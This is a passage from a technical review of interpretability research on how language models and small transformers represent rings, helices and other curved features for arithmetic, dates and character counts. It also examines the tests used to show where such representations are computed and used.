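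For harmonics 14, 41 and 42, the products must then come mainly from the MLP's nonlinear step. Suppose a neuron receives cos A + cos B, which equals

2 cos((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2)

After the negative values become zero, the Fourier series of the output contains cos(A + B) with a coefficient of 8/(3π²), or about 0.27. Neurons that receive waves with other phases produce the same term with other phases, and the output weights can combine these terms into a clean cosine and sine of A + B.

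Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, plus the products of any two of these terms. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 outputs with their fits raised the loss by only 3%.

### Before and after the first nonlinear step

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that attention performs the multiplication. They trained four architectures to add modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. The other two were MLPs without attention, one receiving the sum of the two embeddings and the other receiving them side by side. A head with constant weights can't multiply the two numbers, so Zhong and colleagues had expected the Clock method with ordinary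 attention and the Pizza method with constant attention.

The study examines what the first-layer neurons receive, before the nonlinear step. It builds on McCracken and colleagues' finding that this input is close to

cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q)

where the phases p and q vary by neuron. These are degree-1 terms, with no product of a and b. In later layers, McCracken and colleagues found degree-2 terms as well, which are such products.

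Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that these phases determine the shape formed by the inputs to the neurons for one harmonic. If p equals q in every neuron, the inputs form a disc, which is the vector sum of the two rings. If p and q are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where each number has its own ring, and neither the torus nor the disc is the ring for the sum.

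The representations in both transformers and in the MLP that received summed embeddings formed a disc, with over 99% of the variance in two principal components. Those in the MLP with side-by-side embeddings formed a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four components. The researchers tracked the shape through networks with up to three layers by counting its holes using Betti numbers. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed cavity. Over 100 training runs of each network, the circle appeared from the second layer onwards, although some discs remained.

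Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method does not occur naturally in practice, but their results conflict with the earlier analysis less than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues found products in the neurons' outputs, whereas the degree-1 terms describe the neurons' inputs. A neuron can turn degree-1 terms into a product, as the coefficient of 0.27 shows.

The two accounts differ about the heads that multiplied in harmonics 35 and 52, because the neurons after those heads should have received products. Neither the theorem nor the study's comparison of phases across 703 trained models of each architecture can settle this, because both assume that the inputs have only degree-1 terms. The two groups also used different moduli and training settings, so heads may multiply in some networks and not in others.

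### A ring hidden by the order of the numbers

A ring can also go unnoticed if the researcher puts the factor's values in the wrong order. Furuta and colleagues (2024) reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no sparse set like the one for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found a sparse set when the numbers are reordered.

Multiplication modulo 7 shows the idea. The powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6 and then repeat:

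| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply two numbers modulo 7, we add their exponents, called discrete logarithms, modulo 6. For example, 4 has exponent 4 and 5 has exponent 5. These add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the number with exponent 3 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 4 × 5 is 20, which is 6 modulo 7. A model can therefore multiply by adding angles if it places the numbers on a ring in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5.

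Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings, to multiply modulo 113, and analysed it with the numbers in both orders. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all harmonics are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embeddings | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
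| Neurons with over 85% of their variance in one harmonic | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. The first three form rings. There are 112 exponents, so frequency 56 takes only two values, one for even exponents and one for odd.

About 80% of training runs with different random starting weights produced this structure, and it also appeared with nine other prime moduli. The evidence that the layers add the exponents' angles comes from how the neurons' activity varies with the two inputs. Nguyen did not remove any harmonics to test whether the model needs them.

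### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition, in which the last digit of the sum wraps around even though the sum itself doesn't. Take 27 + 35. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, the last digits 7 and 5 are at 252 and 180 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, where the digit 2 is.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Like Fu and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models' representations of numbers were partly periodic. They described each number with a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with rings of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

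"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, across its 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use these copies to build the helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Adding the copies could produce the linear part of the new helix, but its periodic part requires a nonlinear step.

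The neurons' inputs fit this division of labour. In layers 14 to 18 they were mainly waves in a and in b, and from layer 19 on, mainly waves in a + b. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed all but about 1% of GPT-J's neurons at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems. It kept roughly 75% of this performance when they replaced the inputs of that 1% with fitted waves.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication itself. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition formulas, but doubling the angle of a vector sum would also produce the rings for a + b. The results therefore show that GPT-J computes new rings, but not that it uses the Clock method. The helix for a + b also described Llama less well than the other two models. They suggest that this is because Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of its input. Such a neuron could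 compute the products directly.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months on a ring, but it doesn't find the answer by moving August half a turn around that ring. The addition happens at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18, where 28 neurons compute the sum using rings with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The same neurons handle weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

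The clearest evidence comes from pairs of month questions with the same answer. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on a ring of twelve months. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the sum in month questions and copied it into ordinary addition problems. The model then gave different numbers for the two sums. Across all the questions, it gave the expected number over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

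At the last token, a ring for the answer month appeared only in layers 22 to 25. Llama therefore passes on August as a number, computes new rings for the sum, and then forms the ring of months. This last step often fails. When the model gave the wrong month, the copied activation still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

### Testing for linear copies

For most features, we don't know in advance what the layers should compute. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, propose a general test of whether a later feature is a linear copy of an earlier activation. They fit a matrix T and a vector b that predict the activation k layers later at the same token:

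v̂ = Tv + b

Here v is the earlier activation and v̂ is the prediction. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the direction of a feature in the later layer, and calculate the R² of the prediction along that direction. They regard the feature as transported from the earlier layer if the R² is high, and as synthesised by the layers in between if it is low.

In the one language model that Szablewski and Masiak tested, many features in layer 10 could be predicted from one or four layers earlier with an R² above 0.95. The R² was generally lower for features in later layers, and it usually fell over longer distances. Layer 21 was an exception to the distance trend, because predictions were worst from ten layers back and improved again from even earlier layers. They do not explain this.

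They also estimated the number of dimensions that take part in linear transport to layer 10. The estimate was 2,198 from one layer back and 1,291 from ten layers back. It comes from the formula

(Σρ²)² / Σρ⁴

where each ρ is the correlation between a direction in the earlier layer and its best match in the later one. This measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If every ρ² were 0.1, the formula would count every dimension of the residual stream, although the earlier layer would predict all of them badly.

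The test's result depends on the inputs as well as the model, as the clock example shows. Suppose the rings for both hours are at the last token before an MLP, and the ring for their sum is there afterwards. If all pairs of hours are equally likely, the best linear prediction of the new ring has an R² of zero, so the test correctly classes it as synthesised. But if the second hour is always 8, the new ring is the first hour's ring turned by 240 degrees. A matrix can do that, so the same MLP would seem to have only transported the ring.

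A high R² can also come from a new combination of old features. Szablewski and Masiak point out that their test classifies such combinations as transported and so undercounts synthesised features.

If the test fails, it shows only that the chosen linear map does not predict the feature from one token's earlier activation. The layers may have computed the feature nonlinearly, or attention may have copied it unchanged from another token. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helix for *a* from the token for *a* to the last token, so the test would fail at the last token even though the heads compute nothing new. The test could also fail because the map was poorly fitted. To distinguish copying from computation, a researcher would have to give the map the earlier activations from every position attention can reach. For a ring, the map would also have to predict the cosine and sine instead of separate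 sparse autoencoder features.

### A mean and a spread inferred from many tokens

Some quantities that depend on many tokens can be computed without the multiplication that modular addition needs. An attention head computes a weighted average, which is nearly enough to estimate a mean. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of comma-separated whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, so it had inferred both the mean and the spread.

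The researchers recorded the activations at the commas and trained a probe at every layer to distinguish nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. The probe at layer 0 was right 87% of the time, and the probe at layer 15, the last layer, was right 99% of the time. Layer 0 here must be the output of the first layer and not the embedding, because every comma has the same embedding, so a probe on it could be right only one time in nine.

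One round of attention therefore makes the mean available, possibly by simple averaging. If the embeddings hold each number's value, a head that attends evenly to 100 numbers writes an average with a typical error of 100/√100, or 10. Choosing the nearest of the nine means would then be correct about 99% of the time. The lower accuracy at layer 0 suggests the first layer's average is less exact than this, and later layers could improve it.

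The model can't just be averaging the whole list, however. When the mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predictions soon centred on 700, but the average of the whole list would still be only 336 after 100 numbers at the new mean. The predicted spread widened at the change and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Giving recent numbers most of the weight could produce both effects. If numbers from before the change still have 5% of the weight, the mean is only 20 too low, but the standard deviation is 133 instead of 100.

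Sarfati and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the nine probe directions span at every layer. This number rose with depth, then dropped at the last layer. The probe directions are those that best separate the means, and Sarfati and colleagues stress that they need not have the same geometry as the activations. The activations follow two curves, one for the mean and one for the spread, but these were found with a PCA at layer 14, so we don't know at which layer the curves first appear.

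The layer-by-layer probes also covered only the mean. The spread would better test whether the layers compute something new, because the variance is the average of the squared numbers minus the square of their average. Attention could compute both averages if the embeddings also hold the squares, but squaring an average takes a nonlinear step. Sarfati and colleagues plotted the curve for the spread using lists whose mean was always 500, so the average of the squares would have been enough to determine the spread. Probing for the spread in lists with different means would show at which layer, if any, the model does the rest of the calculation.

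## Whether a manifold is used at the layer where it is visible

We can't infer which layers use a quantity from which layer computes it. In Llama 2-7b, Modell could still decode a title's release year at layer 20, but changing the year there no longer changed the model's answer.

A manifold can easily stay visible in layers that don't use it, because layers only add to the residual stream. Suppose an attention head in layer 6 reads the character count and uses another direction to encode that the line is nearly full. Unless a later layer erases the count, its curve will look as clear at layer 20 as at layer 5, even if nothing after layer 6 reads it.

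A layer can also use a curve that a plot does not show. Most plots show only the first three principal components of the centroids. If three other patterns vary more strongly with the count, for example because activations change sharply just after a newline, a ring for the count would fall into the fourth and fifth components. An attention head could still use the ring, because its matrices can pick out a direction with little variance and amplify it.

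### Patching one layer at a time

Subspace patching tests use directly. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in the factor, a base prompt with activation h and a source prompt with activation s, both recorded after the same layer. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the factor's subspace, the patched activation is

h + UUᵀ(s − h)

It has the source's value inside the subspace and is otherwise the same as h. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and records an output y, such as the log-odds of a newline. The effect of patching after layer l is

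E(l) = (y_patched − y_base) / (y_source − y_base)

The effect is 0 if the output does not change and 1 if it moves all the way to the source's output. U has to be refitted at each layer because the curve may lie in different directions from one layer to the next.

A patch at layer 3 changes the input of every later component, so a large effect there does not mean that layer 4 reads the factor. The effect also tends to fall with depth, even when late layers use the factor. Suppose ten heads at different depths read the count from the same directions and contribute equally to the prediction. If a patch before all ten has an effect of 1, a patch after the sixth has an effect of 0.4. To find out which components read the count, a researcher can give the patched activation to one head or MLP at a time and the original activation to the others.

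One of the controls this test needs is to patch or remove random subspaces, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Matching the number of dimensions is not enough, because a random subspace of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions contains, on average, only k/d of a vector's squared length. For six dimensions in a residual stream of width 4,096, that is 0.15%. The leading components of a centroid curve usually contain much more, so removing them might do more damage just because it changes the activation more. A fairer control scales the random change to the same length as the real one.

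The patched coordinates should also lie on the curve. Removing a subspace sets its coordinates to zero, which for a ring of months centred on zero is a point equally far from every month. If the output then gets worse, the later layers may be reacting to an unfamiliar activation rather than to a missing month. Using the coordinates from another prompt, or the average coordinates for another month, avoids this problem.

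Attention can also retrieve the old value from a neighbouring position, so when Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they set the previous token's count to match, six characters below the new value. They also warn that a subspace found with PCA may contain other features, but consider this less likely for the character count because its subspace is active at most tokens, which leaves less room for other features.

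### The character-count spiral in Gemma 3 4B

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for Haiku's curve in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers. They wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at line widths from 30 to 80 characters, averaged the activations for each character position, and plotted the averages at six layers.

In the early layers, the averages lay along a line that was compressed at one end, so some positions were hard to tell apart. At layers 18 and 22 they formed a smooth spiral, similar to the one in Haiku at layer 2. For layer 26, the paper's text describes the curve as gaining grooves, perhaps from higher harmonics, but the figure's caption describes it as dissipating. The difference matters because extra harmonics make neighbouring counts easier to distinguish.

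The paper is also inconsistent about what the figure shows. The text and the figure's title refer to the residual stream, while the caption refers to the strongest activations of MLP neurons. If the figure shows the residual stream, the smooth spiral does form late. If it shows neurons, it is evidence only that the neurons at layer 18 respond to particular counts, and the residual stream could have held the spiral since layer 2.

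The residual stream seems more likely, because a later passage also says the curve becomes defined there at layer 18. The linear probes that Sinii and Balagansky trained on this model also performed best at layer 18, though they were rather weak.

The claim about causal effect is made in a single sentence, where the subspace is described as "more strongly causal" in layers 0 to 5. The appendix on line breaking gives no method or numbers for this, so we can't tell whether the test included random subspaces or kept the values on the curve. According to the same sentence, removing neurons in the later layers still slightly reduced the accuracy of newline predictions, so the model probably makes some use of the count there too.

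The interventions on Haiku also changed early layers, so the results of both studies indicate that early layers matter, and this is not a failed replication of the Claude study. The results differ on where a smooth curve is visible, and several differences in method could contribute to this. For example, the Claude study used varied prose instead of one novel, and lines of up to 150 characters instead of 80.

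In both studies, the averages for high counts come only from wide lines. In the Gemma data, a count of 78 can occur only in lines wrapped at 80, so the curve may partly reflect line width. The two studies also used different ranges of widths.

Gemma could also count in its early layers without a spiral. A single attention head whose weights shrink as the line of text grows would place the counts along a geometric line compressed at one end, which later layers could still use. Testing this would require breaking down the curve in Gemma's early layers into the outputs of individual heads, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Haiku.

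### Moving along the curve or straight across

If a model uses a curve, moving an activation along it should change the output in an orderly way. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. A typical question was "What day is four days after Monday?"

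They averaged the last-token activations over all prompts with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through these averages in the first 64 principal components. They did the same for the model's output probabilities, which gave a second curve of natural outputs. They used layer 28 of 32 for all four tasks because they wanted a late layer where the shapes would be fully computed.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model from one answer to another by replacing the activation with each of 50 points on a path between the two averages. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. The probability tended to jump between non-neighbouring answers when the path was a straight line.

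These jumps suggest that the curve is not a flat ring. Suppose the model scores each day by the inner product of the activation with that day's vector. On a flat ring of radius 1, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday scores 0.20 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 for Monday and Thursday, so the days in between still score higher. But if the curve has a constant and two equally strong harmonics, like the earlier rippled curve, the halfway point scores 0.06 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.54 for Monday and Thursday. The output then goes from Monday to Thursday without passing through Tuesday or Wednesday.

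To measure how natural the outputs were, they calculated

−log Σ √(p_i q_i)

at each point, where p is the steered output distribution and q is the nearest distribution on the curve of natural outputs. They then added up the 50 values. In the table, lower totals mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Prompts | Total along the curve | Total along the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
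| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The totals are 2.6 to 3.0 times as high for the straight line as for the curve. But the weekday total of 0.93 averages only 0.019 per point. An output that stays on Monday and then jumps to Thursday is close to a natural output nearly all the time, so the jump adds little to the total. The order of the intermediate answers is better evidence that the curve matters.

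The comparison was not quite equal, because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation and curve steering replaced only the 64 components. Straight-line steering therefore also erased anything else the activation contained about the prompt. This can't explain the results for weekdays and letters, because the activations of 49 prompts differ in at most 48 dimensions. The 64 components hold all of those differences, and the rest of the activation is the same for every prompt. The unequal replacement could have affected the results for ages, which used 909 prompts.

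Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs. Starting from a straight line, they searched for activations that would make the output follow the curve of natural outputs. The path they found was closer to the activation curve than the straight line was. For weekdays, R² was 0.77 for the path and 0.42 for the straight line, and for ages it was 0.47 and 0.24.

These results support the arrangement of the averages more than the exact shape of the curve between them. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, and if that average makes the model answer "Tuesday", any other path through it will give the same answer at that point. A path of straight segments from each day to the next might work just as well. If it did, that would also fit the separate states that *Spokes, not a Ring* found for the days.

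The choice of layer also limits what the results show. Layer 28 is close to the output, and the curve there represents the answer to the question. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds in layer 18 and forms the ring of months only afterwards. Steering at layer 28 therefore changes an answer the model has already computed, and can't show that the model used a ring to compute it. Wurgaft and colleagues leave intermediate quantities, such as the character count, for future work.

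They also tried the method on a small recurrent network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's position formed a closed curve even though position is not periodic, because the visually distinctive frames at the two ends of the track had similar activations. A closed curve therefore does not prove that a factor is periodic. Moving along the curve made the car move smoothly, while moving along the straight line produced blurred frames and then a jump.

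### Steering at an earlier layer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. They divided a factor's values into 5 to 10 groups, averaged the activations in each, and steered along straight segments from one average to the next. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "hot" after a sentence about the weather. The outputs changed smoothly and predictably, so straight segments can be enough to steer at least some factors.

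But their method does not always keep the activation on the curve. They added the difference between the chosen point and the overall mean to a base prompt's activation without first subtracting the base prompt's own value. Suppose the days lie on a ring of radius 1 and the base prompt is about Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday gives a vector of length 2, and choosing a day three days away gives one of length 0.45. The patch in the Claude study avoided this by subtracting the average for the true count.

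The problem is smaller for temperature, because its activations lie roughly along a line and the base prompt came from near the middle. The method description includes no comparison with random directions or with a single straight line from one end to the other. The experiment shows that these directions affect the output at layer 19, but it is weaker evidence that the model follows the curve.

### A curve split among learned directions

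Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a whole curve. In what they call capture, a small group of features spans the curve's subspace, and the same group is active for every value. In tiling, each feature is active over one stretch of the curve.

They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture, which they call dilution. Many overlapping features were active for each value, and reconstructing a curve well took many more features than the curve has dimensions. When the values were years, some features responded to a decade, and others responded to the last digit and so became active again every ten years.

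In a causal test, strengthening one feature pushes the activation off the curve because the neighbouring features do not change to match. Removing one feature may have little effect if others cover the same values, so an experiment that removes features one at a time, like Mishra's on Chronos, can underestimate how much a model depends on a factor.

The researcher should therefore change the whole group of features, but must find it first. Features that belong to the same curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which features are active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. The model recovered separate groups for temperature and colours. They also found that individual features differed between autoencoders, but positions along a curve matched well.

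Some of the divisions may come from the model itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Of the eight features with the clearest peaks at particular character counts at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven closely followed a single MLP neuron. Features that had such a peak and matched a neuron's weights first appeared at layer 18.

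This does not show that the count is missing before layer 18. If the early layers represent it as a compressed line, no feature needs to peak at a particular count.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues had found the neurons that perform addition. Removing the contributions of the transcoder features that match these neurons reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so in this case the structure is visible and important at the same layer.

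### Explaining the gap in Gemma

An early patch reaches more of the components that read the count, which may explain part of the gap between layers 0 to 5 and layers 18 to 22. Any remaining gap has at least three possible explanations.

Gemma may use the count in early layers and represent it again in later layers, where little or nothing uses it, as with the release years in Llama 2-7b. But removing late neurons slightly reduced newline accuracy, so the late spiral probably has some use. Gemma might use the early count to predict line breaks and the later one mainly for something else.

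Alternatively, the spiral may exist in the early layers but be hidden by other quantities with more variance, such as line width or the number of tokens since the newline. The linear probes are evidence against this, because they can use directions with little variance and still did best at layer 18. But they don't rule it out, since a probe that predicts the count as a single number can miss part of a curve.

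The early patch may also have disturbed more than the count. Almost everything Gemma computes depends on its first few layers, so changing other information there could damage many predictions. In Haiku, removing the count subspace hardly affected tokens other than newlines, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report a similar comparison for Gemma.

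An experiment could separate these explanations using pairs of prompts with the same line width, number of tokens since the newline and final words. The prompts would differ only in the length of the earlier words on the line, and therefore in character count. The researcher would swap the count between them within the fitted subspace, one layer at a time, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same magnitude.

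| Explanation | Swap in layers 0–5 | Swap in layers 18–22 | Additional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use, later display | Line breaks and the later spiral both shift | Line breaks hardly change | Line breaks stay shifted if the old count is restored at layer 18 |
| Other quantities hide the early curve | Line breaks shift | Line breaks may also shift | A spiral appears in early layers after removing line width and token number |
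| Patch disturbs more than the count | No more effect than a random change of equal length | Line breaks may shift | Removing the subspace also harms other predictions |

The most direct test of the late spiral is to swap the count at layer 3, which should also move the spiral at layer 18, and then restore the original value in the spiral's subspace from layer 18 onward. If the line breaks return to normal, the early count affects them through the spiral. If they stay shifted, the model has already used the count or is carrying it forward in other directions.
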